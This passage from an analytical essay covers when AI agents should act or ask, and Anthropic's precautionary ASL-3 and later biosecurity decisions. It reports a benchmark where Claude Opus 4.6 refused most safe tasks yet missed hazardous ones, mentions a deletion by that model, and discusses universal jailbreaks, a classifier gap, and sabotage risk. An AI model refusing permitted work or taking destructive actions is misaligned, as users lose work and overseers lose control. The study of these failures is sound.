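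Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones. In the safe scenarios, the user had supplied the missing information and clearly authorized the action. Each model ran under three conditions: with no special policy, with a written instruction to be careful, and with checkpoints outside the model. Before a tool runs, the checkpoints check that the required information is present and the current state has been confirmed, and a separate model judges whether the user has approved the action. The table shows the share of hazardous scenarios in which the system stopped and the share of safe ones in which it did the task.

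| Model | No policy: stopped / did the task | Instruction: stopped / did the task | Checkpoints: stopped / did the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

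Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion, failed to do the task in most of the safe scenarios. Without a policy, it also failed to stop in 38 per cent of the hazardous ones. A model can therefore be both too cautious and too reckless, and making it more cautious in general would reduce its failures to stop but increase its failures to do safe tasks.

The written instruction made GPT-4o block so many safe actions that it was almost useless. If 1 action in 100 is hazardous, the instruction would stop 30 more hazardous actions in every 10,000 actions but block about 7,400 more safe ones. It would be worthwhile only if a hazardous action did at least 250 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The checkpoints improved both figures for GPT-4o because they checked for specific conditions that distinguished hazardous scenarios from safe ones.

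The evidence for usability is limited. GPT-4o's 92 per cent is 22 of 24 scenarios, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 98 per cent, and the models are older than the ones Li and colleagues tested. The company's engineers would also have to write the conditions for every tool, which is a large job if an agent can use hundreds of them.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both use matched pairs of cases, where stopping is right in one case and wrong in the other, so an agent cannot score well by always acting or always asking. Their results differ partly because Li and colleagues' puzzles contain all the information needed to see that a question is pointless, while an agent working in a company's systems often has to find out what it doesn't know.

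### Bad confidence estimates and new conditions

The scoring rule assumes that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model is 95 per cent confident in each of its answers to a group of questions, but only 80 per cent of them are right. At t = 0.9 it will answer, because its confidence implies an average gain of half a point per question, but it will actually lose an average of one point per question.

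Conformal prediction corrects for this by using the model's past results, but the system then asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. With KnowNo, it still chose the right plan in 87 per cent of the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for the main model.

Very low failure rates also require many examples. A target of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 scenarios. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores in the list, so the system has to keep every option and ask every time.

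None of this protects a robot that moves to a different kitchen. Samani and Atkeson point out that tests estimate a model's reliability only for inputs like those tested. Updating the language model can cause the same problem, because the old cut-off may not suit the new model's probabilities. The robot would not detect either change from its own confidence, so its owners would have to keep checking a sample of its actions, including those it took without asking.

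### Rare errors that do the most harm

Under a limit on the average failure rate, a melted microwave and the wrong soft drink each count as one failure. Suppose a robot with a target success rate of 85 per cent performs 1,000 tasks, and in 20 of them the wrong choice would put metal in the microwave. The robot could make that choice all 20 times, do everything else correctly, and still exceed its target with a success rate of 98 per cent. Kyburg and Teng's limit on the share of false conclusions has the same weakness. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme also does not distinguish between errors of different magnitudes.

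Designers could remedy this by setting a separate limit for dangerous tasks. To hold failures in the microwave tasks to 1 per cent, they would need at least 99 labelled examples of such tasks, which may be hard to collect for a rare event. Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism for errors that matter even when they are rare. For instance, a metal detector could stop the robot from starting the microwave, even if the language model was confident. Such a mechanism protects only against foreseen dangers, but it does not depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

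### People who stop reading the questions

Every method that asks for help relies on someone paying attention. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want approval requests to name the action and its key details, so that users authorize something concrete instead of "clicking through a vague warning". The Uber operator in Tempe showed how attention fades when a system rarely needs it. Attention can also fade when a system asks often and the right answer is nearly always yes.

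Asking more often can then let more errors through. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. If it asks about all 1,000 and the user reads 60 per cent of the questions, four dangerous actions go ahead. If it asks about only 100, including nine of the dangerous ones, and the user reads 95 per cent of them, between one and two go ahead. Asking about every action would be safer only if the user read more than about 86 per cent of the 1,000 questions.

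These reading rates are invented, and neither KnowNo's tests nor the checkpoint experiment measured how real users respond after weeks of questions. A company could measure this response with the records that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want agents to keep of every pause and its outcome. The company could occasionally insert a harmless request that the user should refuse and count how often the user approves it.

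## Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, 2025: assuming danger when it cannot be ruled out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against people using it to make biological weapons. The company had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but its tests could not rule this out, so it acted as though the model needed them.

### The threshold and the rule

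Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's earlier models all had ASL-2 protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

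The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company deploy a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger protections were in place. Opus 4 did not clearly fit either case. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reads the policy as requiring the stronger protections whenever the company has not determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. But the announcement also says the policy "allows" the decision, so it is unclear whether Anthropic thought it had a choice.

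### What the tests found

Anthropic used two kinds of test. A rule-out test can show that a model falls below a threshold, and a rule-in test can show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually require trials with people. The main results for Opus 4, from Anthropic's system card for the model, pointed in both directions:

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Claude Opus 4 |
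|---|---|---|
| People draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon | Risk acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without the model; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times, but every participant made critical errors |
| Long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Questioning by biosecurity experts | No fixed score | Substantially more risk at some steps, but errors that would stop many attackers |
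| Knowledge questions about bioweapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33, one fewer than the previous model |
| Designs that evade the screening of DNA orders | A working design that evades several screening methods | None |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The ratio between the scores, 2.53, was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

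That caution was justified. Anthropic gives each average as plus or minus 13 points but does not say what the 13 points represent. Even if they are the spread between individuals, which would make the averages fairly precise, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6.

The trial also could not have shown significant extra risk by its main criterion, because the control group scored 25 per cent and a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. If the company had required proof of danger before adding protections, this trial could not have provided it.

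Anthropic did not presume danger every time a test failed to rule it out. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the virology tasks, so these tests did not rule out danger for that model either. Anthropic still released it under ASL-2, because experts found it clearly weaker than Opus 4 and its ratio in the planning trial was only 1.70.

### Reversing the default

In the notation of the Shuttle advisor, the two possible policies are:

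- OrdinaryProtection ← not ShownDangerous
- StrongerProtection ← not ShownFarBelow

The first rule treats a model as safe unless it is shown to be dangerous, and the second reverses the burden of proof by treating it as dangerous unless it is shown to be safe. In May 2025, the evidence on Opus 4 established neither ShownDangerous nor ShownFarBelow, so the first rule called for ordinary protection and the second for stronger protection.

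| | Safe unless shown dangerous | Dangerous unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| Result for Opus 4 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
| What would defeat it | A trial in which the model gives novices significant help, or a real case of misuse | Tests that put the model well below the threshold |
| If the tests are inconclusive | Ordinary protection continues | Stronger protection continues |
| If the defeater comes late | People may already have misused the model | Users have put up with needless refusals for longer |

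The second rule concerns which protections to apply, so Anthropic could follow it without believing that Opus 4 was dangerous, much as a hospital can withhold penicillin from a patient it has not yet asked about allergies. The company said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model had not reached the threshold.

An undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a conclusion, can bring the protections back. In the planning trial, Anthropic tested an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. If the difference between versions had turned out to matter, the company would have had to withdraw its finding that Sonnet 4 was well below the threshold, and the second rule would have required ASL-3 without proof of danger.

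Testing is slow, which also favours the second rule. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models really help, but that the results remained ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Under the first rule, even a clear result would often come too late to affect the release of the model tested.

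### The protections and what they cost

The central protection is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and can block an answer as it is being written. They initially covered only biological weapons, and they are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted researchers. To protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run Claude without any safeguards, it introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes a file as large as the model slow to copy out.

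| | The model is below the threshold | The model is past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary protection | No extra cost | Someone may get significant help with a weapon, and nobody can take back the instructions or a stolen copy of the model |
| Stronger protection | Refused legitimate requests, extra computing and delay, for no benefit | The same costs, but attackers have to get past the safeguards |

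Suppose that the protections impose a burden of 1 unit and would prevent an expected harm of 1,000 units if the model were past the threshold. They are then worthwhile unless Anthropic is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the model is below the threshold. A trial with about nine people in each group cannot justify that much confidence.

The calculation depends on what other companies do. If a rival offered an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers could use that model instead, and Anthropic's safeguards would prevent much less harm while still costing 1 unit.

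Anthropic published few figures on the drawbacks of its safeguards. In its 2025 report, it predicts "only moderate compute overhead" and false alarms in a narrow range of traffic. The research version of the classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described earlier that year, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. That is about 3,800 extra requests refused per million, presumably nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic says it had reduced false alarms significantly by the time of the release, but gives no new rate.

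A year later, Anthropic took a far more disruptive precaution. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, so users still got an answer. The alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while researchers improved the classifier.

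In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Anthropic acknowledges that the model is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It has not estimated how much this harms medicine, although delaying a treatment can also cause irreversible harm.

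### OpenAI's similar decision

OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this level, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High and activated the corresponding safeguards. It did the same with GPT-5 the following month.

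Both companies applied protections designed for a proven danger to a suspected one. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a model at the next level, "Critical", it must also have them during development. Wrongly presuming that a model is Critical can therefore delay the company's own research as well as inconvenience users.

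OpenAI later faced similar uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity capabilities.

### Whether the presumption held

In February 2026, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had crossed the biological threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either.

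The wording changed over the following months. In mid-2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, a level it now calls CB-1. Webull's summary of the company's August risk report likewise describes Anthropic as acting as if its models had crossed this threshold. In September, Anthropic moved from presumption to a finding, judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 does have CB-1 capabilities. Because that finding concerns a much stronger model, it does not show whether Opus 4 needed its protections in 2025.

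Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections but changed the rule behind them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July commits the company to maintaining or improving the protections. It also recommends requiring every leading developer to make "a strong argument" that its models will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This keeps the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it, and it will not commit to following all its recommendations for the industry if its competitors do not.

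Cost helps explain the difference, because a rule that requires protection whenever danger cannot be ruled out is easier to keep when the protection is affordable. Anthropic found that it could introduce ASL-3 at reasonable expense while acting alone, but it thinks some protections for more capable models may be out of reach for any single company.

The company has used a similar approach for risks other than weapons. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although the policy required one only for models past the threshold.

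### Listing what could defeat a safety argument

A developer that has to show its system is safe can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the developer to include possible defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and either refute each one with evidence or record it as a remaining doubt.

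A standard example in this literature is the claim that a light will come on when someone presses its switch. The defeaters are a blown bulb, a lack of power, and a disconnected switch. An engineer can refute the first by testing the bulb, but the test has a possible defeater of its own, since the engineer may have tested the wrong bulb. If so, the doubt about the bulb returns. Researchers have translated Assurance 2.0 cases into answer set programs so that software can check which claims an unresolved defeater would overturn.

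Applied to Anthropic, the claim might be that nobody outside the company can get extended help with a biological weapon from its protected models. The following defeaters are an illustration and do not come from a safety case by Anthropic:

| Possible defeater | Evidence that could refute it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a universal jailbreak | Sustained attempts by outside testers to find one | Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before release, and Anthropic identified remedies |
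| Someone steals the weights | Security audits and simulated attacks | The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, so this doubt remains |
| Some conversations bypass the classifiers | A comparison of all conversations with those the classifiers checked | This was true for 11 months |

The third defeater came to light in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's own account that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them could not have screened out even an attacker with basic skills.

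A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations. A search for flagged conversations from these platforms would have found none, whether or not anyone had misused the model. This shows the weakness of the closed-world assumption, since the absence of a record is good evidence that nothing happened only if the system was keeping records.

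Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that other such gaps exist. It also changed the risk assessment in its February report from "very low" to "low", because the report had not considered the contractor platforms.

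A list of defeaters would have helped only if someone had thought to include "some conversations bypass the classifiers". But that possibility is fairly obvious, and checking it requires no knowledge of biology.

### Companies that judge their own evidence

Anthropic designed the policy, chose the tests and decided what the results meant, although the consultancy Deloitte graded the planning trial and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to develop other tests. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing it, still normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

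Critics point to a change in the threshold for novel weapons, now called CB-2. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" well-resourced attackers, but since May 2026 it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Soon after the change, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such attackers but did not cross the threshold. It might well have crossed it under the old wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the new definition leaves out other ways a model could help. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about.

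MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for the latest CB-2 determination. It finds that most of the case is based on tests in which the model failed to give people good strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance. Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests, and Anthropic withholds some results for the sound reason that they could help attackers, so the public has to rely on the company's word.

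Anthropic's main reply is that it discloses its failures and opens its reasoning to review. The contractor gap is public because the company published it. Anthropic also gave confidential material to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so that it could review another part of the February report. That part argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be very low, but if a company has to show that its model is safe, an inadequate argument should count as a failure to show it.

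Such reviews are mostly optional. The policy requires one when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also demand a review but had not done so by August 2026.

Self-assessment was less worrying for Opus 4, because doubt led to more protection and Anthropic had little to gain from vague tests. With CB-2, the company applies safeguards even though it judges that its models fall short of the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* therefore proposes formal warning levels, so that decisions about such models follow stated criteria. But crossing CB-2 would also trigger a recommendation for much stronger security against theft, which Anthropic has not committed to meeting on its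 own, so uncertain evidence about the threshold favours Anthropic on security even as Anthropic judges that evidence.
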